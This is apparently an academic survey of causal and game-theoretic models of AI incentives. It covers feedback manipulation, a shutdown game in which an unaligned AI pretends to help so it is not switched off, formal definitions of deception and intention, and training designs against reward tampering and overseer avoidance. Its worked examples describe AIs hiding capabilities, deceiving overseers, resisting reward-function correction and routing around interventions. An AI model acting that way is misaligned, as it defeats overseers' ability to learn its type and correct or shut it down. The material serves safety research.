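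An ordinary multi-agent influence diagram can't represent an agent with a false prior, because it assumes all the players have correct beliefs about the game and about one another. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) removes this assumption by giving each player its own diagram, which includes its beliefs about what the others believe. In the paper's example, an AI system hides its abilities because it thinks a human is testing it for dangerous ones. The human is actually testing its honesty and can see what it is hiding, so he doesn't deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium in either player's diagram.

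### When feedback reveals nothing about preferences

T's agent has a problem of its own, which is how to interpret feedback that somebody else may have manipulated. Ward proves a simple result about this. Let $m(T)$ be the behaviour that an observer sees from a target $T$, and suppose that:

1. the manipulator can make the target behave in any way it likes;
2. the behaviour it chooses does not depend on the target, so $m(T)$ stays the same whatever the target is like.

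Then the observer learns nothing about the target's reward function from the target's behaviour. By the first assumption, the observer sees $m(T)$, and by the second, $m(T)$ would be the same if the target had wanted something else. The feedback is therefore equally likely under every set of preferences, so a Bayesian observer who sees it does not change his beliefs about those preferences.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Still, the vaccine game shows how that assumption could hold. Under the threat to destroy everything, T's overseer gives in whatever his weight is, since any vaccines are better than none, so his agent learns nothing about it from his silence.

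If the threat were weaker, anyone who knew about it could learn about the preferences of T's overseer from his response. Suppose he prefers type two, and M's agent threatens to impose a loss of only 20 if he speaks. Speaking then gets him 70. Staying silent gets him 68 if his weight is 0.2, so he speaks, and 77 if it is 0.3, so he gives in. Ward makes the same point in a corollary, which says that behaviour can be informative if the manipulator treats different targets differently and the observer knows how.

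Ward also remarks that this problem arises even without manipulation, as long as the observer can't tell whether any has occurred. It's true that the observer may no longer be able to rule out any preferences with certainty, but he may still learn a good deal. Suppose T's overseer is equally likely to prefer either type, and there is a 20% chance that someone has forced him to say "type one". If the overseer says "type one", the probability that he means it is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. If he says "type two", he certainly means it. The observer learns nothing from the overseer's answer only when he is sure that it was manipulated.

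In most real cases, the manipulator probably controls only part of the feedback. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study how several agents can learn from a dataset of preferences when an adversary may have arbitrarily altered a limited fraction of it. The rest of the data still carries information about what people want, whereas in Ward's theorem the manipulator controls everything the observer sees.

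Other agents make direct learning even harder. The likelihood that links a user's preferences to his feedback must also account for what those agents might do to him, which his own agent may never observe.

### Once the agent knows what its overseer wants

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward's summary, asked whether the shared value prior is only a temporary solution, since an agent eventually learns all it can about its reward. It then has nothing to gain by observing the other overseer and starts to manipulate him. Shah was already wary of building potentially false assumptions into agents, and thought it especially bad to do so for a temporary benefit.

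The vaccine game supports this objection, although the outcome depends on what the agent learns. Suppose M's agent has discovered that its overseer's weight is exactly 0.52. It now knows to make the mixed batch, and it wants T's agent to do the same. T's agent will do so if its overseer is silent. M's team gains 3.2 from silencing him if he would have said "type one" and 6.8 if he would have said "type two", so M's agent makes the threat. But if the weight is 0.8 and the prior is true, T's overseer must also prefer type one, and M's team would lose 22 by silencing him. Real similarity between people can therefore still protect them after the agent has nothing left to learn. The protection fails when their preferences are close but favor different options, or when the prior was false.

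Ward accepted both of Shah's points, which he had listed as drawbacks in the summary, and was not sure whether to endorse the prior. He defended it as the right type of solution, meaning an assumption about the training environment that encourages agents to cooperate. He suggested that an agent might remain uncertain for longer if its overseer was also unsure what he wanted, or if the designers modelled the overseer's preferences as changing over time or between contexts. This might delay the problem, but if the overseer's preferences can change, the agent may be able to influence them. Ward found it hard to think of a more robust solution, because in a world with many agents, they seem bound to have incentives to manipulate each other.

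Adding more people weakens the prior further. Another commenter on the summary pointed out that an agent may need to observe only a certain number of unmanipulated people to learn what its overseer wants, and can then manipulate the rest. Ward agreed, and noted that several potential manipulators would face a social dilemma. Each benefits if the others leave a person's feedback alone, but if any of them manipulates that person, none can learn from the feedback.

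## Deceiving an overseer who can shut the system down

In the shutdown game, a person has to find out what an AI system wants, and he can shut it down if he doesn't like the answer. This reverses the roles in the vaccine game, where AI agents have to find out what people want. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) adapts the shutdown game from a 1987 signalling game by the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps.

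The AI has a type, $V$, which is 1 if it is aligned with the human's preferences and −1 if it isn't. The two types are equally likely, and only the AI knows which one it is. It chooses $D_S$, which is 1 if it helps humans and −1 if it doesn't. The human sees this choice and then chooses $D_T$, which is 1 if he leaves the AI running and −1 if he shuts it down. Their utilities are

$$U_S = V D_S + 10\,D_T, \qquad U_T = V D_T.$$

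An aligned AI likes helping and an unaligned one dislikes it, but both care ten times as much about staying on. The human gains 1 if he leaves an aligned AI running or shuts down an unaligned one, and loses 1 otherwise. He gains nothing from the help itself, so it matters to him only as evidence of the AI's type.

### Three drawings of the human

Suppose an analyst draws the shutdown decision as exogenous. The AI then can't change the second term of its utility, so it maximises the first. It helps if it is aligned and refuses if it isn't, and by the path criterion it has no control incentive on the shutdown decision. The AI also looks easy to supervise, because its behaviour shows whether it is aligned. A human who believed this analysis might reasonably decide to shut down every AI that refused to help, but that would make the analysis false, because the shutdown decision would then depend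 on what the AI does.

In the second drawing, the human follows a fixed rule of shutting the AI down unless it helps, so $D_T = D_S$. An unaligned AI now gets −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing, so it helps. It has a control incentive on the shutdown decision because if it helped but the human responded as though it had refused, it would get −1 − 10 = −11 instead of 9.

The third drawing gives the human a decision node and a utility of his own. The analyst then looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the other's. In one equilibrium, both types of AI always help, and the human leaves the AI running but would shut it down if it refused. The help therefore tells him nothing about the AI's type, so he is right half the time and his expected utility is 0. If he knew the type, he would always be right and his expected utility would be 1.

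The second and third drawings predict the same behaviour for different reasons. A human with a fixed rule might think that only an aligned AI would help. The human in the equilibrium knows that an unaligned AI would help too, and he leaves the AI running because he has no better option. Shutting down every AI would also give him 0, so if he were even slightly more suspicious, the two drawings would predict different behaviour.

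### A more suspicious human

Suppose instead that the AI has only a 0.4 chance of being aligned and everything else stays the same. If both types always helped, the human would expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from leaving the AI running and 0.2 from shutting it down, so he would shut it down. An unaligned AI would then have no reason to help. But if only aligned AIs helped, the human would leave every helpful AI running, and unaligned ones would start helping again.

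The only equilibrium is one in which both sides randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that an unaligned AI helps and $r$ the probability that the human leaves a helpful AI running. The human is willing to randomise only if a helpful AI is equally likely to be of either type, so

$$0.4 = 0.6\,q, \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The unaligned AI is willing to randomise only if helping and refusing are worth the same to it. Refusing gives its type away and is worth 1 − 10 = −9. Therefore

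$$-1 + 10r - 10(1 - r) = -9, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

The table compares the three drawings of this variant. For the first, it assumes that the human leaves every AI running.

| How the analyst draws the shutdown decision | How often an unaligned AI helps | How often the human leaves a helpful AI running | Unaligned AI's utility | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Never | Always | 11 | −0.2 |
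| Fixed response rule | Always | Always | 9 | −0.2 |
| Decision of his own | Two thirds of the time | One tenth of the time | −9 | 0.2 |

The first drawing misses the deception, and the second greatly overstates its success. Once the human can adapt, an unaligned AI gets −9, the same as if it refused to help and let him shut it down. Its pretence still harms the human, who gets 0.2, the same as if he shut down every AI without looking at it. He would get 1 if he knew the AI's type. The pretence also harms aligned AIs, because he shuts down nine tenths of them.

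The human's trust depends on how much staying on matters to the AI relative to helping. If it mattered 100 times as much, instead of 10, he could leave only one in a hundred helpful AIs running before every unaligned AI found it worthwhile to pretend. Real overseers don't choose at random, but an AI would face the same one-in-ten odds if it met many different overseers and a tenth of them trusted it.

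A fixed response rule can therefore be a reasonable approximation. When at least half of all AIs are aligned, a human who knows that all AIs help can do no better than leave them running, and the rule predicts the AI's behaviour correctly. When fewer than half are aligned, the rule describes a human who takes all help at face value, while the equilibrium describes one who knows the AI's policy exactly, including how often it pretends. Most people who supervise a new system are probably somewhere in between.

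### Influence, signalling and deception incentives

A control incentive on the shutdown decision doesn't show whether the AI deceives the human, threatens him or simply does good work. To separate deception from other kinds of influence, Ward and colleagues define three incentives, each of which holds or fails at a particular equilibrium:

1. The AI has an **influence incentive** on a variable if it could have played some policy that is not a best response, and the variable would then have come out differently however the human best responded.
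2. It has a **signalling incentive** for $V$ if it has an influence incentive on the human's decision but would have none at any equilibrium of a game in which he could see $V$.
3. It has a **deception incentive** about $V$ if it has a signalling incentive for $V$ and the human's decision differs from the one he would make if he could see $V$ and the AI kept the same policy.

A multi-agent influence diagram has no node for beliefs, so the second and third definitions compare what the human does with what he would do if he knew the truth. They do this with a counterfactual game, which is the original game with an extra information link from $V$ to the human's decision.

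In the original game with an even prior, the human shuts down no AIs at the equilibrium where the AI always helps. If the AI helped only when aligned, he would shut down half of them, so the AI has an influence incentive. If he could see the AI's type, he would shut down exactly the unaligned AIs whatever they did. The influence would then disappear, so this is a signalling incentive. It is also a deception incentive, because at the equilibrium he shuts down none of the unaligned AIs.

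"Signalling" is an odd term here, because an AI that always helps conveys no information, but the definition deliberately includes an incentive to hide information. The definition also implies, sensibly, that nobody can have an incentive to deceive the human about something he can already see.

The requirement that the influence disappear when the human sees $V$ can hide deception when the AI also coerces the human. Suppose an unaligned AI both hides its type and threatens to cause damage if the human tries to shut it down. The threat would still work on a human who knew the AI's type, so the AI has no signalling incentive and therefore no deception incentive. An analyst who used only the third definition would miss the deception. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

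The word "incentive" can also mislead. In the variant with a 0.4 chance of alignment, an unaligned AI gains nothing by deceiving the human, because it gets −9 whether it pretends or gives itself away. Yet it still has an incentive to deceive under the definition, which compares the equilibrium with any policy that isn't a best response. One such policy is for aligned AIs to refuse and unaligned AIs to help. The human would learn to interpret this behaviour in reverse and would always decide correctly. The definition counts the resulting change in his decision as an incentive.

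### Which equilibrium?

The even-prior game has other equilibria, and in some of them the AI never helps. Suppose the human leaves every unhelpful AI running and would shut down a helpful one. An aligned AI then gets −1 + 10 = 9 by refusing and 1 − 10 = −9 by helping, so it refuses, and so does an unaligned one. The human has no reason to change his rule, because both types behave alike and he never meets a helpful AI.

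This equilibrium requires the human to believe that an AI that helped would probably be unaligned. That belief is hard to defend, because an unaligned AI gets 11 by refusing and could get at most 9 by helping, so only an aligned AI could gain by helping. Ward and colleagues planned to narrow down the equilibria with standard refinements, and they mention subgame perfection and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Neither would remove this equilibrium, because in this game they don't restrict what the human believes about behaviour that never occurs.

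An analyst can avoid choosing among equilibria by asking what holds in all of them, as Hammond and colleagues do for some of their causal questions about games. In every equilibrium of the even-prior game, both types of AI behave alike and the human gets 0. The analyst can therefore be more confident that the human loses by not knowing the AI's type than about how the AI will hide it.

### When the truth is best for the human

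Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful about $V$ if the human, responding as well as he can, acts as though he had seen $V$ himself. The policy of helping only when aligned is truthful in this sense. They prove that in a two-player game where the AI has a signalling incentive, the AI has a deception incentive if and only if its policy is not truthful.

They also state a theorem that the target, here the human, gets the highest expected utility when the AI's policy is truthful, provided that the AI's choice affects his utility only through his own decision. The main step is that extra information can't hurt someone who uses it rationally, since he can always ignore it. Under a truthful policy, the human does as well as if he had the information, so in the shutdown game he gets a utility of 1 instead of 0.

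The condition holds in the shutdown game only because the AI's help has no value to the human. Suppose each AI that helps gives him an extra $h$. If every AI pretends to be aligned, he gets $h$. If only aligned AIs help, he gets $1 + h/2$. He prefers the deception whenever $h$ is greater than 2, because unaligned AIs do useful work for him while they pretend. Anyone who thinks an unaligned AI could do great damage will think the threshold should be far higher than 2, but the example shows why an overseer might not examine a useful system closely.

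The theorem needs a second condition, which Ward and colleagues don't state. Their proof compares a policy with the same policy plus a view of $V$, but the theorem compares it with every other policy, including those that reveal something else. Suppose an overseer must guess two independent yes-or-no facts. A correct guess is worth 1 for the first and 10 for the second, and the AI can send him only one yes or no. If it truthfully reports the first fact, he expects 1 + 5 = 6. If it truthfully reports the second, he expects 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. The truth about $V$ is best for him only if $V$ is the only hidden fact that matters, or if reporting it doesn't keep the AI from reporting something more important.

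### SmartVault and deception as a side effect

In SmartVault, another of Ward and colleagues' examples, the AI has nothing to gain from the human's ignorance, unlike the AI in the shutdown game. They adapted the example from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A diamond is equally likely to be in a vault or not. The AI knows which and can either say so plainly or give an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. It earns 1 for the accurate prediction and nothing for the plain one. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and earns 1 if he is right.

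The AI gives the coordinates, and the human is right half the time. If the AI had told him plainly, he would always have been right, so it has an influence incentive on his guess. He would also have been right if he could have seen into the vault, whatever the AI did. The AI therefore has a signalling incentive and, since he still has to guess, a deception incentive.

The control-incentive criterion does not detect a problem here, because no path leads from the human's guess to the AI's utility. His confusion is a side effect of an objective that rewards precision. In the shutdown game, an analyst could correct a mistaken verdict by giving the human a decision node. The same change doesn't help in SmartVault, where the analyst can model the human in full and correctly conclude that the AI has no control incentive on his guess, while the human still doesn't know whether his diamond is missing.

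Few people would call this deception, because the AI's prediction is true and the human isn't led to believe anything false. The AI is more like a doctor who answers a patient in Latin. Ward and colleagues accept that the generality of their definition is both a strength and a weakness. Finding that a system has no incentive to deceive even in this broad sense is a strong assurance, but finding such an incentive doesn't show whether the system is scheming or just bad at explaining. They suggest separating the two by asking whether the influence comes with a control incentive or is a side effect.

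### Withholding what the AI has not seen

The definition also covers an AI that conceals something it doesn't know. In the revealing/denying game, an AI and a human share control of nuclear weapons. A secret intelligence report predicts an incoming attack with probability $p$. The AI can't read the report, but it decides whether the human can. The human wants to launch if and only if the report predicts an attack, while the AI never wants him to launch. Each gets 1 for the outcome it wants and −1 for the other.

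If $p$ is 0.7, the human will launch unless he learns more, and a launch gives the AI −1. Passing on the report gives the AI an expected 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it passes the report on. If $p$ is 0.3, a human who learns nothing won't launch. The AI then withholds the report, because it gets 1 by doing so and only an expected 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 by passing it on. As a result, the human's expected utility is 0.4 instead of 1.

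Under the definition, the AI has an incentive to deceive the human in the second case but not in the first, although its objective is the same in both. Someone who tested it only when an attack seemed likely would see no deception.

Whether withholding an unread report is deceptive depends on what one expects of the AI. Ward and colleagues distinguish an honest agent, which accurately signals what it believes, from a truthful one, which accurately signals the facts. The AI in this game violates only the second standard. They base their definition of deception on truthfulness because an agent could remain honest by manipulating its own beliefs, for example by deliberately avoiding reading any report it might have to share.

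### Intention and false belief

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception closer to the usual one, which requires intent. An agent deceives a target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the agent doesn't believe it.

The definitions of belief and intention are both based on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if, roughly, it would have been willing to choose another policy had the outcome been guaranteed.

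Their example is a war game much like the shutdown game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends and the opponent doesn't attack. The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

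In the even-prior shutdown game, an unaligned AI that helps is deceptive under the new definition, but an aligned AI with the same policy is not, because the human's belief about it is true. The earlier definition applies to the equilibrium as a whole and can't distinguish the two AIs. The AI in SmartVault also isn't deceptive under the new definition, because it doesn't care what the human guesses and so doesn't cause his guess intentionally.

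This definition can't be applied to a human modeled as a fixed node. Under the definition, the human has a belief about the AI's type only if he would act differently on learning it. If his fixed rule is to shut the AI down unless it helps, he would leave a helpful AI running even if told it was unaligned, so he has no belief about its type that the AI could make false. Sahbane and colleagues therefore require the target to be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, one that adapts its policy. When the human's response rule is fixed, an analyst can find that the AI has a control incentive on his decision but can't find that it deceives him.

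Sahbane and colleagues hold the target's policy fixed in their experiments on training agents not to deceive. They choose a policy that is already a best response and argue that it remains one because the agent rarely has reason to lie. This argument is reasonable because their experiments have nine strong signallers for every weak one. It would not be reasonable if most signallers were weak, just as the fixed rule fails in the shutdown game when most AIs are unaligned.

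### The trouble with reading beliefs off behaviour

A behavioural definition of belief suits AI systems because it can be applied without settling what goes on inside them. But it attributes a belief to anyone who makes a decision, even if they are undecided. In the even-prior shutdown game, the human thinks the AI is as likely to be unaligned as aligned. He leaves it running because he has to do something, and by this definition he therefore believes it is aligned. Shutting it down would have served him equally well, but he would then have counted as believing the opposite. In the variant where he randomises, the belief attributed to him changes with the random outcome, although his evidence is the same each time.

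The definition also fails to separate an AI that hides what it knows from one that hides what it has never seen, even though that was the purpose of distinguishing honesty from truthfulness. An AI that always helps acts the same whatever its type, so by this test it has no belief about its type, even though it can observe that type. It therefore automatically meets the third condition, that the AI doesn't believe the false statement. The AI in the nuclear game also meets this condition automatically, because it withholds the report whatever is in it. If the report does predict an attack, the human acts on the false belief that it doesn't, and the AI counts as deceiving him whether or not it has seen the report.

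Another gap in the definition is that it requires the AI to intentionally cause the human's decision but not his false belief. Suppose a company's brochure has convinced him that its AI is aligned, and he will leave it running as long as it also does his taxes. If the AI is unaligned and does his taxes in order to stay on, all three conditions hold, even though it did nothing to mislead him. A stricter definition would require the AI to intentionally cause the belief as well, but the analyst would then need to represent that belief separately from the decision it leads to.

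### Intention and control incentives

Since the definition depends on intention, it matters how intention relates to the control incentives of earlier sections. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention formally for an agent with a single decision. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative it could have followed. The agent intends a set of outcomes $Y$ if

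$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big],$$

where the right-hand side is the utility of the alternative if $Y$ nevertheless turned out as it would have under $\pi$. The guarantee can apply in some circumstances and not others, and the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes and circumstances that makes the inequality true. This excludes side effects. In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as well. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway wouldn't stop him.

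We can apply this to the even-prior shutdown game by holding the human's rule fixed at "shut it down unless it helps". An AI that always helps gets 11 if it is aligned and 9 if it isn't, for an average of 10. An honest AI, which helps only if aligned, averages (11 − 9)/2 = 1. If the human were guaranteed to leave unaligned AIs running, the honest policy would average 11. That is more than the 10 from always helping, so the AI that always helps intends to stay on when it is unaligned. No guarantee is needed for the aligned case, because an honest AI would help then anyway.

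Whether the AI intends to stay on depends on which alternative policy its own is compared with. Compared with never helping, the AI intends to stay on whatever its type, because never helping averages 10 only if the human is certain to leave both types running. In the variant with a 0.4 chance of alignment, the honest policy is as good for the AI as its own, even without a guarantee of staying on. Compared with honesty, the AI therefore doesn't intend to stay on, and it deceives nobody under Sahbane and colleagues' definition. Under the 2022 definition, the AI does deceive in the same equilibrium.

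*The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that the path criterion is sound and complete for intention, as it is for control incentives. Modeling the overseer as a fixed node therefore rules out, by assumption, both control incentives and any intention to influence him.

In a particular model, an agent can still have a control incentive on a variable without intending to influence it. The earlier recommender, whose most clickable posts slowly bore the user, has a control incentive on his boredom but doesn't intend to bore him, because less clickable posts would be even less attractive to it if they were sure to bore him just as much. Intention includes only the effects that gave the agent a reason to act, so it is closer to what people usually fear from an AI that manipulates its overseer.

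Intention also depends on how the agent sees the world. In an example from philosophy, a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He caused the death he wanted but didn't intend to cause it that way. Similarly, an AI that doesn't think it can affect its overseer can't intend to, even if it does affect him. To work out what an AI intends, an analyst therefore needs a diagram of the world as the AI represents it, which may be wrong about the overseer.

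### Inferring intentions from tests

An AI's model of the world is difficult to examine directly, so Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a behavioural test. If the AI changes what it does when an outcome is guaranteed, that outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the test is correct for an agent that acts optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

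The test has been tried on the language model GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that it gave the first answer to get him medical attention.

In another, less clear result, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. The paper suggests that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make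 the explosive.

The same problem would arise with an overseer who can shut an AI down. He could test the AI by promising to leave it running whatever it does, then seeing whether it still helps. If it stops, it was probably helping in order to stay on. But if it continues, it may not believe the promise. An AI that suspected a test would have a strong reason to keep helping, since the overseer could still change his mind.

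### Persuasion that uses only true statements

An unaligned AI could try to stay on without saying anything false. It might list the tasks it has done well and leave out the rest. Neither definition of deception requires a false statement, since both depend on what the human does and what he would do if he knew more. If he leaves the AI running but would have shut it down had he known its type, the omission can count as deceptive.

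Assuming equilibrium probably makes this tactic look weaker than it is, because real people often fail to allow for what someone hasn't told them. The human in the third drawing knows the AI's policy, so he knows that it mentions only its successes, and he discounts them. His beliefs are therefore correct on average, by the same arithmetic as for direct learning. The AI can keep him from learning its type, but it can't make him overconfident, on average across all the AIs he might meet, that it is aligned.

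True statements can also change what a person wants. Suppose the AI gives the human an accurate and moving account of everyone who depends on it, until he would leave it running even if he knew it was unaligned. Learning its type would no longer change his decision. By the 2022 definition, the AI therefore has no signalling incentive and no incentive to deceive him. By Sahbane and colleagues' definition, he no longer has a belief about its type, so he can't have a false one. The AI may therefore count as deceptive if it only partly persuades him, but not if it persuades him completely.

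None of the shutdown game's three drawings can represent this kind of persuasion, because even the third fixes what the human wants. His utility is $V D_T$ whatever the AI tells him. If an analyst added an arrow from the AI's choice to the human's preferences, the ordinary path test would show a possible control incentive on those preferences, since they affect whether he leaves the AI running.

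## Training an agent to treat the overseer as fixed

Designers can sometimes train an agent to have no reason to influence its overseer by calculating its reward as if the overseer would stay the same whatever the agent did. A diagram with a fixed overseer then correctly shows what the agent maximises, although the agent could still influence the actual overseer.

If users' opinions are held fixed, the recommender that chooses between a neutral and a polarising first post gets 1.0 clicks for the neutral post and 0.9 for the polarising one. The polarising post actually gets 1.1, so an analyst who uses the fixed-opinion figures to predict what a click-maximising recommender will do will wrongly predict the neutral post. Designers who use those figures as the recommender's rewards don't make this mistake, because their recommender will show the neutral post, though they give up 0.1 clicks per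 user.

It therefore helps to distinguish a diagram of the world from a diagram of the objective. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) draw the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and note that this may differ from the structure that produces its data. Engineers can check a missing arrow in a diagram of the objective by reading their own code, because it is a claim about how the training process calculates reward, whereas a missing arrow in a diagram of the world is a claim about people. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) recommends that designers also measure whether an incentive they have installed changes what the agent does.

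### Predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model instead of for real clicks. The model estimates what the user would click on given his original opinions. In the new diagram, the posts and the model of the user have arrows to predicted clicks, but the user's later opinions do not. The recommender still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, so it still selects posts that suit him, but changing his opinions would not increase its reward.

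The design holds the user's original opinions fixed, so the designers need a model of those opinions that is free of the recommender's influence. If they train the model on records of whole sessions, it will learn that users click more on the second post after a polarising first one. Showing the polarising post first then gives a higher predicted total of clicks, so the recommender polarises its users even though it is never rewarded for a real click. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

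The designers also have to stop updating the model, at least with data that the recommender has influenced. If they retrain it every month on recent clicks, a recommender that plans more than a month ahead can gain by changing what next month's model learns. But a frozen model also misses changes in taste that the recommender didn't cause.

### Agents that judge the future by their current reward function

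An overseer who corrects an agent's reward function wants the corrections to take effect, so he can't simply freeze the function on the first day. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who faced this problem when he designed programs that could rewrite their own code, had the agent evaluate each plan with the reward function it has at the time. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. At step $k$, the agent values a future state $S_t$ at

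$$R^k_t = R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

where $\Theta_k$ is the reward parameter in force at step $k$. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, an agent that starts out earning reward for rocks no longer gains by flipping the diamond parameter, because diamonds would still count against it by its current standard.

How an agent responds to corrections depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If the user changes the reward function, the agent will start to pursue something else, which is bad according to its current reward function. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to prevent the change. The causal path runs from its action to the next reward parameter, then to its next action, and then to a state that it evaluates with the old parameter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes in Claim 2 that the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for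 its reward function is to preserve it. On the board, this agent avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks.

Designers can instead make the agent plan as if it would pursue its current reward function forever, even though it won't. According to Claim 3, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the reward function. It walks past the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds.

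Both claims assume that rewards depend only on states and that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might alter it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. Claim 2 also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes might alter the function just to see how the user reacts. Claim 3 doesn't need this assumption, because its agent plans as if it would never observe a later reward function.

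The agent in Claim 3 treats its reward function as fixed when it plans, but it doesn't treat the overseer's preferences as fixed, and it adopts whatever reward function he installs next. This makes it easy to correct, but also gives it no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. It doesn't seek corrections either. On the board, it meets the user only because he stands on its direct route. If he had stood in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks. It also doesn't prepare for a change of objective, so it might bury a diamond in its way one step before the user told it he wanted diamonds.

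Langlois and Everitt found a related effect in standard learning algorithms when an overseer sometimes overrides the agent's actions. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 10 by getting through a corridor past its overseer, or 8 by taking a detour. The overseer stops it in the corridor half the time, so the corridor is worth only 5 on average. An algorithm that searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward will learn to take the detour, which avoids the overseer. Q-learning, a common algorithm, calculates each action's value on the assumption that the agent will then carry out the best action available. It therefore values the corridor at 10, and the robot takes the corridor as if the overseer never intervened.

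They prove that this holds in general for algorithms with Q-learning's objective. These algorithms learn the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to hide from the overseer or get around his constraints. Another algorithm, Sarsa, ignores the overseer if its updates use the action the agent intended to take next. If they use the action he allowed, the agent may steer towards places where he interferes less. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. The algorithm treats a broken arm that no longer responds as another modification of the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself.

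### The feedback a safe policy would have produced

In direct learning, the agent treats feedback as evidence about what the user originally wanted, which requires designers to specify how people with different preferences would respond. Counterfactual reward functions avoid this requirement. The designers choose a safe policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, that should have little influence on the user. The agent then maximises the reward function that the user would have given it if the agent had followed that policy from the start.

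The diagram for this design is a twin network, which has two copies of most variables. One copy describes what actually happens, and the other describes what would have happened under the safe policy. The reward combines the two:

$$R_t = R(S_t; \tilde\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the actual state and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward parameter from the counterfactual copy. No arrow leads from the agent's real actions to $\tilde\Theta_t$, so the agent can't change the standard by which it is judged. It can only find out what that standard is, partly by looking at the corrections it really receives. Every path from those corrections to its reward passes through its own later actions. This leads to Claim 5, which has the same three assumptions as Claim 2. The agent's only instrumental goal for its real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

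In the earlier example, the agent could give its user a sales talk about rocks before asking what he wants. If the safe policy is to ask a plain question, the agent's objective depends on the answer he would have given to that question. The talk can't change that answer and makes it harder to discover, so the agent asks the plain question.

The agent has to know how the user would have responded, but it can learn this from experience, provided he responds the same way in both worlds. If the safe policy on the rocks-and-diamonds board is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that has learned how he makes corrections can predict that he would have switched the reward to diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. The choice of safe policy matters because if it had been to stand still, the user would never have corrected the reward function, and the agent would have gathered rocks.

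This agent can also ignore a legitimate complaint. Suppose a user objects to something he sees the agent doing that it wouldn't have done under the safe policy. He wouldn't have objected in the counterfactual world, so the objection may not count. As a remedy, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that the agent also ignore future changes to its learning process when it plans. The user could then switch the agent to following its current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

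### Path-specific objectives

These designs all keep some variable out of the calculation of what the agent gains. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* gives a general method for doing this. The method applies to what the paper calls delicate state, a part of the world that an agent could easily harm on purpose and that designers can't easily write a reward for. For example, designers may not know which political views a user ought to have, or may think it wrong to rank them. They may also want to keep roles separate, as when a judge must apply the law without considering the political consequences.

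Let $Z$ be the delicate variable, $a$ an action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Training then takes three steps:

1. Work out how $Z$ would develop if the agent took the default action. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
2. Simulate the action $a$, but give $Z$ the values from step 1.
3. Pay the agent the total reward from this simulation.

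Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the agent's choice, the objective is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

In the nested counterfactual that defines a control incentive, only one variable responds to a different action. Here, every variable except $Z$ responds. The two-post recommender would earn 0.9 for the polarising post instead of 1.1.

Designers can choose the values of $Z$ in several ways. The paper tests three of them in a simulated recommender system, described in the last column of the table.

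| Source of the values | What the designers need | Values in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The variable's present value | A record of it, and little change expected | Each user's original preferences |
| A rule for how the variable usually develops | Knowledge of its normal development | Each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step |
| A trusted policy | A good enough simulation of the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |

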